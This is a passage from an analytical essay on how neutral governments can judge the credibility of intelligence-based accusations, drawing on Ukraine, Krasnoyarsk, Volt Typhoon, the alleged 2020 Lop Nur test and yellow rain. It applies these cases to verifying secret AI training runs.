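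*US sought China's help to avoid Ukraine invasion* (Fromer, 2022) reports the same account from a senior Biden administration official. This adds little, because the official was anonymous and might have been one of the original sources. Even different officials would presumably have relied on the same intelligence. The story is itself an unproven American claim about secret intelligence, and officials gave it to reporters just after the invasion, when they had reason to embarrass China. The rebuffs are easier to believe than the message to Moscow, since Zhang said much the same at the Security Council in January.

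The Chinese officials may not have believed what they told the Americans. Dylan and Maguire note that journalists heard of a "Western intelligence report" alleging that China had asked Russia not to invade until the Beijing Winter Olympics were over. If that report was right, at least some Chinese leaders thought an invasion was possible. But China began evacuating its citizens from Ukraine only after the war started, which suggests that at least its embassy was unprepared.

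Whatever they believed, Chinese officials had an obvious reason to be suspicious, because the United States would have welcomed a quarrel between China and Russia whether or not an invasion was coming. They would have similar doubts if American officials told them that a country friendly to China was secretly training a large AI model. The Americans should expect anything they showed in such a meeting to reach the accused government, so they should show only intelligence whose exposure they could accept.

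### How far being right repaired the record

Some intelligence scholars think the Ukraine warnings restored reputations that Iraq had damaged. This is plausible for NATO members, which had received detailed briefings and watched the predictions come true. France removed an intelligence chief whose assessment had been wrong.

There is less sign of a recovery elsewhere. In February 2023 a Reuters journalist asked Wang Wenbin, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, about a report that the United States might release intelligence showing that China was considering sending weapons to Russia. Wang answered that the intelligence was most likely "chasing shadows and smearing China", and suggested that the Americans instead release what they knew about the explosions on the Nord Stream pipelines (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference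 on February 23, 2023*, 2023). The evidence had not yet been published, so its quality could not have affected his answer. China was also the accused state, and Wang would probably have said the same even if American intelligence had never made a mistake.

The surveys by Chaudoin and Lim are better evidence about neutral countries. In October 2024, more than two years after the warnings came true, an American accusation against Russia still lowered people's belief in Russian guilt. Chaudoin and Lim did not run the same experiment before the war, so American credibility may have risen from an even lower level.

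A neutral state has good reason not to judge every American claim by the 2022 warnings about Ukraine. Those warnings concerned troops that commercial satellites could photograph and an invasion that would either happen or not within weeks. Even then, American officials wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days. The claims about Iraq concerned hidden programmes in a closed country, and disproving them took an invasion and a long search. An allegation of secret AI training looks more like the claims about Iraq.

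Successful warnings can also harm the accuser's track record. *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, raises the concern that frequent warnings could make the United States look like the boy who cried wolf. If Putin had called off the invasion because the Americans had exposed it, many people would have concluded that he had never planned one. The same problem would arise if a laboratory quietly cancelled a forbidden training run after being accused, unless the accuser had kept evidence of the preparations.

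An accuser could still make dated predictions, which were one strength of the Ukraine warnings. It might predict that a particular laboratory would release a model with certain abilities before June, or that a data centre's electricity use would fall sharply in March when training ended. Correct predictions would suggest that the accuser had real access to the laboratory, but they would not prove that the training broke an agreement. The laboratory might also change its schedule to make the accuser look wrong.

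### The election files of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 President Trump released intelligence in a televised address that he said showed Chinese interference in American elections. He said China had illicitly obtained 220 million voter files, and he accused members of the intelligence agencies of suppressing information about this. According to Reuters' *Trump claims China interfered in 2020 vote, contradicting US intelligence findings* (2026), some White House officials had worried beforehand that the release could mislead people. Trump had an evident interest in the subject, because he still falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election and wanted Congress to pass stricter voting rules before the midterms.

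Unlike most of the Ukraine releases, this one included documents, which reporters could compare with the speech. One CIA document was about an election in Venezuela. In another, analysts judged that vote-counting systems would be difficult to manipulate widely enough to compromise the results. According to a third, China was trying to spy on Joe Biden's campaign but did not then intend to interfere covertly in the outcome.

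The voter records were real, but it was less clear how China had obtained them. Frontado (2026) found in *Many allegations, little evidence* that several documents described the data as public, commercially bought or possibly leaked earlier. One intelligence report described an unidentified Chinese entity that had a list of data sets believed to have leaked, including about 204.8 million American voter records from 2016. Having such a list is weaker evidence of theft than having the data, and neither shows that anyone changed a vote.

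Deese (2026), in *How China stole voter registration from 220 million US citizens*, took the files more seriously, emphasising that China had acquired data on Americans, including records from 18 states. One can share that concern and still doubt the president's speech. According to SC Media's *Declassified documents detail China’s analysis of U.S. voter data* (2026), Chinese intelligence apparently used voter data to match identities and for political analysis. That would be worth knowing whatever happened in 2020. But DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump stretches declassified China intelligence into broader 2020 election claims*, concluded that the records did not undercut the longstanding findings about that election. American agencies had reported in 2021 that they saw no sign of any foreign attempt to alter voter registration, voting or the count.

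A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, denied any interference before Trump spoke. This time, prominent Americans also rejected the president's claims. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called them "totally bogus", and two of the three major television networks declined to show the address on their main channels. Warner had political reasons to object, but anyone could read the documents and see that they did not support the speech.

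The 2026 release gives neutral governments a reason to discount later American accusations against China, including the September 2026 accusation about AI distillation. They saw a president make a large claim that the intelligence did not support, on a subject that mattered to him personally. People who remember that the claims about the 2020 result were unfounded may also dismiss the part of the release that was true, which is that China collected voter data.

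The episode reflects better on the intelligence agencies than on the president, because their analysts had written down conclusions he did not want and the published files included them. A neutral state could reasonably give more weight to a future claim about AI training if it came with the analysts' own documents, including their disagreements.

Reporters could refute Trump's speech within a day because he had published the files. Future presidents who want to exaggerate may therefore release less, unless neutral governments treat missing documents as a reason to doubt the claim.

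## What rivals deny in public and accept in private

In July 2026 a Chinese embassy spokesman denied that China had interfered in American elections. President Trump had not yet made the accusation, so the denial cannot have been a judgement of the evidence. Governments also deny claims they know to be true, and outsiders usually learn this only later, from archives or leaks.

### Why governments deny true claims

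Governments deny in public what they accept in private partly to avoid penalties. Morse and Pratt found in experiments that denials make people less certain of a government's guilt and less willing to punish it. Denials also let other governments that would rather not impose sanctions keep saying that the facts are unclear.

A denial can also draw out evidence, so the accused government may learn how much its accuser can prove. It would not find this out by confessing at once. When Russia's ambassador asked the Security Council where the figure of 100,000 troops came from, the Americans could either reveal more of what they knew or leave the question unanswered, and Russia stood to learn something from either response.

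Denials can save face for both sides. A leader who openly claims an attack seems to dare the victim to respond, but a denial lets the victim hold back without looking weak. Researchers tested this in three survey experiments with Americans in 2022 and 2023. Respondents read a fictional report that a foreign navy had attacked American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sunk two of them. The attacker's foreign minister either claimed responsibility or denied it.

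In the first experiment, with 954 people, independent observers said the ships looked Iranian. Iran's denial lowered support for retaliation by nearly 14 points on a 100-point scale, support for an airstrike by 22%, and support for war by 19%. The researchers estimated that doubt about who was responsible explained 32% of the effect, less worry about America's reputation 22%, and feeling less insulted 10%. These shares are less certain than the effect, because the researchers randomised the denial but not the doubts and feelings that followed it. When the ships looked Qatari, the effect was about 50% larger, and doubt explained 60% of it, probably because people found a denial from a friendlier country more plausible.

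The third experiment again used an attack blamed on Iran, but added evidence from eyewitnesses, satellite images, intelligence from several governments and investigative reporting. With this evidence, Iran's denial had less than a quarter of its original effect on support for retaliation, and the effect was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The denial still made people less certain that Iran was responsible. Strong public evidence therefore seems to remove most of the advantage a government gains by denying an attack rather than boasting about it. An earlier experiment, about an explosion at a NATO base, found no significant difference between a Russian denial and a Russian admission.

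A government can also behave suspiciously when the accusation against it is false. In 1985 the Pentagon claimed that the Soviet Union had two ground-based lasers that could attack satellites, and published a drawing of one firing from the Sary Shagan test site. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, uses internal Kremlin papers to describe what followed. In February 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov proposed inviting Americans to see that the claim was wrong. Communist Party staff objected that visitors would quickly realise how old the equipment was, and the Central Committee rejected the idea. When American scientists visited in 1989, they found lasers no more powerful than industrial ones on sale in the West. A Chinese laboratory might likewise turn inspectors away because its chips were worse than its competitors supposed.

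### Public and private messages in the Berlin crisis

If public statements reveal so little, a government might learn more from a rival's reply to a private accusation. The theory of costly signals gives little reason to expect this, because a leader can abandon a private statement without public embarrassment. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) tested how private messages worked during the Berlin crisis of 1958–63, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, threatened to end Western access to West Berlin.

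Katagiri and Min collected more than 18,000 documents, many of them once secret. State Department telegrams recorded what Soviet officials said privately, and translated broadcasts and press releases recorded what they said publicly. White House papers showed how worried American officials were. Katagiri and Min divided the texts into 300-word passages, read a sample for signs that the Soviet Union was willing to use force, and trained a statistical model to classify the rest. They also used the New York Times to identify 91 hostile acts, including the building of the Berlin Wall, seven nuclear or missile tests and 81 cases of military convoys or transports being held up. They compared the number of threats and hostile acts each week with the number of White House documents that expressed concern about Soviet resolve.

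Hostile acts had the largest effect. In the long run, one more hostile act raised the number of White House documents expressing worry by 12% to 15% of its weekly average, depending on the version of the model. One more private threat from a senior Soviet official raised it by 5% to 8%. One more public threat raised it by 2% to 3%, an effect that was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Katagiri and Min think public statements had less effect because officials speaking in public address their own citizens, allies and enemies at once, so foreign listeners struggle to tell which words are meant for them. In October 1973, the Nixon administration put American forces on high alert to warn the Soviet Union during a war in the Middle East. Many Soviet leaders concluded that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from Watergate. A Chinese official could similarly see a public accusation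 about AI as a move in American domestic politics, especially after the election files of July 2026.

The study's evidence for ranking acts above words is stronger than its evidence for ranking private words above public ones. When the model included only senior officials' statements, the estimate for public threats was so imprecise that their effect could have matched that of private threats. The gap was clearer when the model included statements by officials of every rank. The study also covers only one crisis, and it concerns threats rather than accusations. Khrushchev knew better than anyone whether he was willing to fight, whereas an American official accusing a Chinese laboratory is describing what somebody else did.

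So the study supports raising an accusation privately to make sure a rival notices it and knows it is serious. It does not show that the rival will believe the accusation, and Chinese officials rebuffed American warnings about Ukraine in private too. A rival might take a senior American official's private accusation about a training run more seriously if the United States also did something visible, such as pausing a comparable run of its own.

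### The Krasnoyarsk radar

A private channel also lets the accused state concede what it still denies in public. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outwards, so that neither side could easily use them to direct a defence of its interior. In July 1983 the United States detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of miles from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. An American general told his Soviet counterpart on the treaty's consultative commission that the radar was a violation, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The Soviet government maintained that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

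At least some Soviet officials knew that the radar violated the treaty. On 24 December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, of the Central Committee's defence department, wrote in an internal note that it "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inland. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, later published the note.

The Americans also withheld information. The Reagan administration said publicly that the radar was part of a system for directing missile defences. But in June 1986 CIA analysts had reported internally that it was meant to close a gap in early warning, and that the Soviet Union had put it in the wrong place to save money and be near transport. Hoffman considers this report accurate. The CIA did not declassify it until 2000. The accusation of a violation was true, but American officials publicly gave the radar a more alarming purpose than their own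 analysts had found. Soviet leaders might have been more willing to admit the violation if they had been accused of saving money rather than preparing for a nuclear war.

In September 1987 Velikhov arranged for three American congressmen, with staff and scientists, to tour the site. They spent four hours there and took about 1,000 photographs. They found shoddy construction and no protection against a nuclear blast, and announced that the radar did not yet violate the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987). They reasoned that an unfinished radar had not been "deployed". The State Department replied that nothing they had seen changed its view. Even a close look at the building could not settle what the treaty prohibited. Inspectors at a data centre would have the same difficulty if an agreement did not define when a training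 run begins.

The next month Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, told the Americans that he would stop construction for a year. In November his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and five other senior officials signed a memo, published by the National Security Archive as *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. They still put "violations" in quotation marks, but suggested mothballing the radar if the United States did the same with its radars in Greenland and Britain. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment if both countries promised not to leave the treaty for ten years. They hoped to trade the radar for American concessions, and admitting a violation would have weakened their bargaining position.

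In August 1988 the Soviet arms control negotiator Viktor Karpov conceded over lunch that the radar was in the wrong location. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on his talks with his American counterpart, General William Burns, records that he asked that, if the Soviet Union gave way, the Americans not "rub its nose in it". Another Soviet negotiator, Yuri Roslyakov, called the radar a stupid mistake. He said that those responsible were dead and that the Americans could not expect a solution that humiliated Gorbachev, according to Ifft (1988), in *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*. In September Karpov added that many people in Moscow opposed dismantling a site that might already have cost a billion roubles, according to Burns's State Department *Memorandum for the Record* (1988).

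Shevardnadze finally told the Soviet parliament on 23 October 1989 that the radar, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) quotes his explanation that the country's leaders had needed some time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this explanation because Shevardnadze had signed the memo two years earlier. The memo did not concede a violation, but Shevardnadze's negotiator had conceded 14 months before the speech that the radar was in the wrong location.

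New evidence does not seem to have prompted the admission. Gorbachev could blame the radar on earlier leaders, the Americans had refused to make concessions in return for its removal, and the dispute was holding up a strategic weapons treaty that both sides wanted. For almost three years between Katayev's note and the admission, the public denials did not reflect what at least some Soviet officials believed.

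### Volt Typhoon

A more recent example is much less certain, because outsiders have no Chinese documents to check. Volt Typhoon is security researchers' name for a hacking campaign against American ports, water utilities, airports and other infrastructure, which the United States blames on the Chinese government. In April 2024 a Chinese government cybersecurity centre and the company 360 Digital Security Group published a report calling the accusation a "conspiratorial swindling campaign" by American intelligence agencies, according to Beijing Review's *China urges U.S. to immediately stop cyberattacks against China* (2024). Two more reports followed that year. Chinese officials had also blamed the intrusions on a criminal group.

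In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that, at a closed meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had acknowledged China's role in the Volt Typhoon intrusions and linked them to American support for Taiwan. Schneier, in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, quotes the Journal's description of the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". Most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission. Many websites then repeated the story less cautiously, saying that China had admitted the attacks.

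The Journal relied on anonymous sources, and one of those it quoted was a former American official. Reports in other outlets add no evidence, since they are all based on the same article. Nobody has published a transcript. The day after the article appeared, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said it distorted the facts, as the Global Times reported in *'Distortion of facts'* (2025). He would probably have said so whether or not the article was accurate.

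The story is plausible, because an official whose government had nothing to do with the intrusions would have had little reason to connect them with Taiwan. But the remarks, even if reported accurately, do not amount to a confession. A Chinese official might have hinted at responsibility to make the Americans believe that China could damage their ports and water supplies in a war over Taiwan. Karpov's private statements are more convincing because he was conceding a point that weakened his position, and because Katayev's internal note supports him.

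Private acknowledgements are also of limited use to a neutral state, which hears of them only if someone in the room talks, and that person is usually on the accuser's side. If American officials said that China had privately accepted a claim about AI training, the neutral state would have one more American claim to check. A statement signed by both delegations would be better evidence, even if it recorded only that they had discussed a particular data centre.

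### Changing conduct without changing beliefs

A state that publishes intelligence may not need its rival to admit anything. Riemer and Sobelman (2023) argue in *Coercive Disclosure* that governments can publish intelligence to put pressure on an opponent, much as they use military threats or sanctions. The opponent learns that someone is watching and may then have to change its plans.

Suppose a laboratory's managers value a forbidden training run at 100 units and would lose 300 if another state proved it had happened. If they put the chance of proof at 20%, they expect to lose 60, so they carry on. Then the accuser publishes a detail that only someone with access to the laboratory could know. The managers raise their estimate of that chance to 50%, expect to lose 150, and stop. The release has not changed anybody's mind about whether the run took place, and the government may still deny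 it.

The managers could also learn from the release how to hide the run better. If they can find the leak and cut the chance of proof back to 10% by spending 20 units on security, they lose only 50 by continuing, and they will resume. An accuser that wants the training to stop should therefore reveal enough to show that it has access without showing the laboratory how to end that access.

Riemer and Sobelman examine Israel's campaign, begun in 2017, against the missile manufacturing programme of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. They also examine Turkey's pressure on Saudi Arabia and the United States after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul in 2018. The Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, announced that officials from Saudi Arabia, the United States, Germany, France and Britain had listened to recordings related to the killing.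 Those governments could judge the recordings for themselves, and because the public knew they had heard them, they could less easily claim ignorance. An accuser with evidence of a training run could likewise show it to several neutral governments and announce which ones had seen it.

Riemer and Sobelman caution that such disclosures can fail, or only partly succeed, against an opponent that is determined or can withstand public and international pressure. A government that thought its security depended on leading in AI might be both. If it stopped a training run after an accusation, outsiders would still have to work out whether it stopped because it had been caught or because the run had finished anyway.

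## Accusations examined by independent scientists: Lop Nur and yellow rain

Reporters could check President Trump's election files by reading them, but checking a claim about an underground explosion or a poison takes seismologists or chemists. Independent scientists have tested two such American accusations with their own instruments. In 2026 they could not tell whether China had conducted a secret nuclear test. In the 1980s they found that "yellow rain", which the United States had called a poison supplied by the Soviet Union, was probably bee droppings.

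### A date without data

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said it was also preparing tests with yields equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT. The American delegation circulated the speech as DiNanno's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), which gave the date of the alleged test but no time, site or measurement.

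The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, however small. China and the United States have signed it but not ratified it. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had never before directly accused China of a violation. Earlier State Department reports had only expressed concern, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*, for example about digging and the use of explosive containment chambers at Lop Nur, China's test site in the western region of Xinjiang.

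Independent scientists had only the date to work from. The treaty's organization, the CTBTO, runs more than 300 monitoring stations worldwide. The CTBTO (2026) said the same day that its network had detected nothing on 22 June 2020 that looked like a nuclear test, but that it could identify only explosions of about 500 tons or more. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, searched public seismic data and also found no sign of a test.

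*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by Rodgers and Bermudez of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared commercial satellite images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and found no significant change. The only earthquake they found in geological databases for the day of the alleged test was about 200 kilometres away and 10 kilometres deep. They called the result inconclusive because China could have used another part of the site, or tested in those tunnels without leaving a mark on the surface. The images also could not have revealed a chamber that was fully dug before March.

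### How a cavity hides an explosion

DiNanno said that China had hidden its tests by "decoupling", which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong shock wave. In a cavity, the blast spreads out before it reaches the walls and pushes on them with less force, so less of its energy turns into seismic waves. A distant seismometer records what looks like a much smaller explosion.

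How much smaller an explosion looks depends on the cavity. In a 2012 report cited by Liang, the American National Academy of Sciences put the greatest recorded reduction at a factor of 70, in salt, and expected a factor of 20 to 40 in harder rock. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) reports that chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities achieved a factor of only about 5 to 10. A 300-ton test would therefore look like about 4 tons in salt, 8 to 15 tons in harder rock and 30 to 60 tons in a tunnel. All of these are far below the CTBTO's threshold.

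Kitov writes that the Soviet Union hid one explosion from every seismometer outside the country by setting it off in a cavity at Azgir. It is less clear how well this method, called decoupling, would work at Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez describe the site as a salt lake suited to decoupling, but Liang notes that China carried out its known tests there in granite and other rock. Kitov estimates that to hide a 1,000-ton explosion, China would need a cavity about 20 metres in radius, which means removing some 33,500 cubic metres of rock. Radioactive gas might also escape through cracks in hard rock, though Osugi (2026) points out in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* that nobody has announced finding any such gas.

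Decoupling muffles a test's seismic signal, so a missing signal doesn't rule out a test. If the network would miss 95% of muffled tests of this size, and would detect nothing on a day without a test, the missing signal has a likelihood ratio of 0.95. A neutral state that had put the chance of a test at 20% should then lower it only to about 19%. But the missing signal doesn't support the accusation either. Concealment explains why the accusation might still be true, but the accuser still has to give a reason to believe it.

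The same would apply to a government that accused a laboratory of hiding a training run by splitting it among several data centres. The government could strengthen its case by saying beforehand which traces even a well-hidden run would leave.

### What the time and magnitude added

On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave details that outsiders could check. In a talk at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, published as *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty* (2026), he said that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 Greenwich Mean Time. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He said it did not look like an earthquake or the rapid series of blasts used in mining.

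The Makanchi station belongs to the CTBTO's international network. The United States had released only the minute at which to look in the station's recording, not a secret recording, so it put no seismic source at risk. People who distrusted Yeaw could examine the signal for themselves.

They did so within days. The CTBTO (2026) reported that its network had detected "two very small seismic events" 12 seconds apart at that time. Both were far below 500 tons, and the organization could not determine their cause from these data alone. Osugi finds it unclear why the CTBTO mentioned them only 11 days after saying it had detected nothing like a test. The two statements are compatible, however, because the signals were too weak to identify as resembling a test.

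NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, also found a small signal. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so it produces mostly compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock. An earthquake, in which two masses of rock slide past each other, usually produces stronger shear waves, which shake the rock from side to side. The signal had strong compressional waves, as an explosion would, but a natural earthquake can look similar when only one good station records it. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR that he saw no "really strong conclusive evidence" (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

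Seismologists can distinguish earthquakes from explosions more reliably when the signal is stronger. A magnitude 4.8 event occurred close to Lop Nur in February 2022. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared recordings from several parts of central Asia and found that the event resembled past earthquakes more than past nuclear tests.

The location of the 2020 event is also uncertain. Yeaw placed it very near the test site, but Osugi calculates that the CTBTO's coordinates are more than 100 kilometres from the site. Those coordinates also put the two events about 59 kilometres apart. Locations estimated from one distant station can be wrong by distances this large, so the coordinates don't show whether China was responsible.

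### Where did the time come from?

The value of the match between Yeaw's time and the seismic record depends on how the Americans learned the time. Kitov, a seismologist, reprocessed the network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020 knowing only the date. He compared the recordings with those of 76 known events in the region, a technique that can detect signals too faint for routine methods. He found 30 events in three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Two-thirds fell between 06:00 and 15:00, which suggested mining and other industry. He did not identify any of them as the alleged test.

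A small tremor somewhere in the region on 22 June is therefore no surprise, but with 30 events in 4,320 minutes, the chance that one falls in a minute picked at random is only about 0.7%. If the Americans had learned the time from a Chinese informant or an intercepted order and then found a signal at that minute, the match would be strong evidence of a deliberate explosion. If they had taken the time from the seismic record itself, a match was certain and adds no evidence.

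Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the United States had any intelligence beyond the seismic readings. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Brumfiel that he takes the claim seriously partly because secret intelligence may support it. His guess is reasonable, but a neutral state that distrusts Washington has no reason to make the same assumption.

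An accuser could remove this doubt without naming its informant by giving the alleged time of the test to a third party before anyone searched the seismic data, and having it revealed after the search. If the accusation concerned a training run, the accuser could first give the third party the start date its informant reported, then compare that date with the data centre's electricity use.

Yeaw's release did establish that there was a real signal at the stated minute, and it let outsiders estimate the event's size. Osugi reports that NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tons if the explosion was not muffled. If a cavity in hard rock had reduced the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, the explosion would have been roughly 60 to 600 tons.

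The release could not establish that the event was an explosion, let alone a nuclear one. Chemical and nuclear explosions produce much the same seismic waves. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, suggests that analysts might have mistaken a conventional blast for a banned test, or misread a small experiment that the treaty permits because it involves no self-sustaining chain reaction. It notes that in 1997 the CIA at first mistook an earthquake for a Russian test.

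### Why the charge of a pretext was plausible

China's foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, called the accusation "completely groundless" on 11 February and said that the United States was fabricating a pretext to resume its own nuclear tests. The denial was routine, but American officials had supplied much of the evidence for his claim about motive.

On 30 October 2025 President Trump had ordered nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. DiNanno brought up that order immediately before he accused China, and said that the order referred to Russian and Chinese tests. He spoke more than five years after the alleged test and one day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired. American policy since the 1990s has also allowed a return to testing if another state tests, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (Rombach, 2026), so a Chinese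 violation was useful to anyone who wanted the United States to resume testing. *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026) reported that by August 2026 Yeaw was arguing that suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations.

The accusation could still be true. The State Department had raised concerns about Lop Nur in 2019, well before Trump's order, although Rombach notes that Trump's first administration had already discussed resuming tests. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest a more innocent reason for the delay. Between 2021 and 2023, American scientists set off conventional explosives to learn what a muffled nuclear test looks like, and the results might have helped them reinterpret the 2020 data. If that is what happened, American officials could have said so with little risk to any source.

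Neutral states showed little interest in supporting the American claim. Before the April 2026 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*, considered it certain that the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, would not criticise China on the basis of American claims. The group's own paper condemned moves to resume testing, a criticism aimed at the United States. China seeks the group's support by repeating its calls for a moratorium, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* (2026). When Yeaw brought what he called new, declassified details to Geneva on 23 February, he acknowledged that some countries might not fully trust American assessments, the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear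 test* (2026) reported.

The test-ban treaty provides for consultations and on-site inspections that might have helped, but only once it is in force, which requires nine more ratifications, including those of China and the United States. In 2025 the United States cast the only vote against a resolution on the treaty in a UN General Assembly committee. A neutral state could fairly ask why a government so sure of its evidence opposed the procedure for checking it. It could ask China a similar question, since Rombach writes that China and Russia both declined the Biden administration's invitation to send observers to the American test site in Nevada.

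### Analyses since the spring

Rombach, at the German institute SWP, published the fullest later assessment in August 2026. He calls the evidence inconclusive but thinks Germany should seriously consider the possibility that China broke the ban. He argues that the second signal, which came shortly after the first, could have come from the collapse of a cavity created by an explosion.

This would be more persuasive if the two signals clearly came from the same place. Rombach also describes them as two explosions that match neither an earthquake nor ordinary mining, a stronger claim than the CTBTO or NORSAR made.

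His argument from size is weaker. He multiplies an apparent yield of 10 tons by 20 to 40 to account for decoupling, and concludes that 200 to 400 tons is too much for a permitted experiment and so points to a nuclear explosion. But the larger figure assumes that somebody muffled the blast in a cavity, which is part of what he needs to show. Without a cavity, the yield was 10 tons, which conventional explosives could have produced.

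Rombach adds that if China does not respond openly, there will be strong grounds to conclude that it carried out a test. China's refusal to explain should raise some suspicion, but the Soviet Union also kept visitors away from its lasers at Sary Shagan, even though they were weak.

On 30 September 2026, the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons set off chemical explosives underground to improve detection of low-yield tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the explosion, in a tunnel, imitated a decoupled nuclear test. If the agency publishes the recordings, foreign seismologists could make better comparisons with the signal from 2020, though they would still have only one good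 recording of the Chinese event.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin weapons in Southeast Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance, after which people bled, vomited and died. American officials said the Soviet Union had supplied the poison to its allies in Laos and Vietnam. Their first physical evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota had found trichothecenes, which are poisons made by moulds, on the sample. The following year the State Department attributed more than 10,000 deaths in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan to chemical and toxin attacks.

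Unlike a tremor, leaf samples can be tested again by a second laboratory. Scientists at the US Army's chemical laboratory and at Porton Down, its British counterpart, tested many more samples and did not find the toxins. They and others did find a great deal of pollen. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, worked with the bee specialist Thomas Seeley and the pollen specialist Joan Nowicke to explain why. The pollen came from plants that Asian honeybees visit, and many of the grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them. These bees leave the nest in large groups to defecate in flight, which produces a shower of yellow spots. Meselson and Seeley were caught in one of these showers in Thailand in 1984. In the 1970s, Chinese scientists had already traced an alarming yellow rain in Jiangsu province to bees.

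American officials replied that the weapon's makers might have added pollen on purpose, to help carry the poison into the body. This was possible, but their case was weaker for depending on it. If one toxin weapon in 20 would contain pollen like this, and bee droppings always do, then the pollen is 20 times as likely to be found in bee droppings as in a weapon (a likelihood ratio of 1/20 for the weapon). Someone who thought the yellow spots were 50% likely to be a weapon should lower that to about 5%.

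Both accusations came with an explanation for awkward evidence, but the one for Lop Nur was better. Both superpowers had tried decoupling, and DiNanno mentioned it in his first speech, before anyone had reported a missing signal. Officials suggested that pollen had been added to yellow rain only after scientists had found pollen in the samples. The Lop Nur findings also left the question open, because a weak signal at a single station was to be expected whether or not China had held a muffled test. Hollow pollen and repeated failures to find the toxins, however, were much more likely if the yellow rain samples were bee droppings. A neutral state therefore had good reason to stay undecided about Lop Nur and ask for more evidence, but it had reason to lower its belief in the yellow rain claim and count that claim against the accuser's record.

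Bee droppings do not explain what made the refugees ill. Meselson and two colleagues, using declassified documents, reported in 1987 that an American team had re-interviewed witnesses in the mid-1980s and could not substantiate many of the early accounts. But some researchers still think the testimony and medical records point to chemical attacks of some kind, and the United States has never withdrawn the charge.

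The yellow rain charge may also have weakened better-founded ones. In January 1984 President Reagan sent Congress a list of Soviet treaty violations that included yellow rain, the Krasnoyarsk radar and a secret biological weapons programme. The radar did violate the ABM Treaty, and the weapons programme was real, but a reader who knew of the evidence that yellow rain was bee faeces had some reason to doubt the whole list. The charge's critics could be wrong too. For years Meselson found it plausible that tainted meat had caused a deadly anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, as the Soviets claimed. He changed his mind after leading an investigation there in the 1990s that traced the outbreak to a military laboratory. He had formed his original view before the yellow rain dispute began, so the dispute cannot have caused his mistake.

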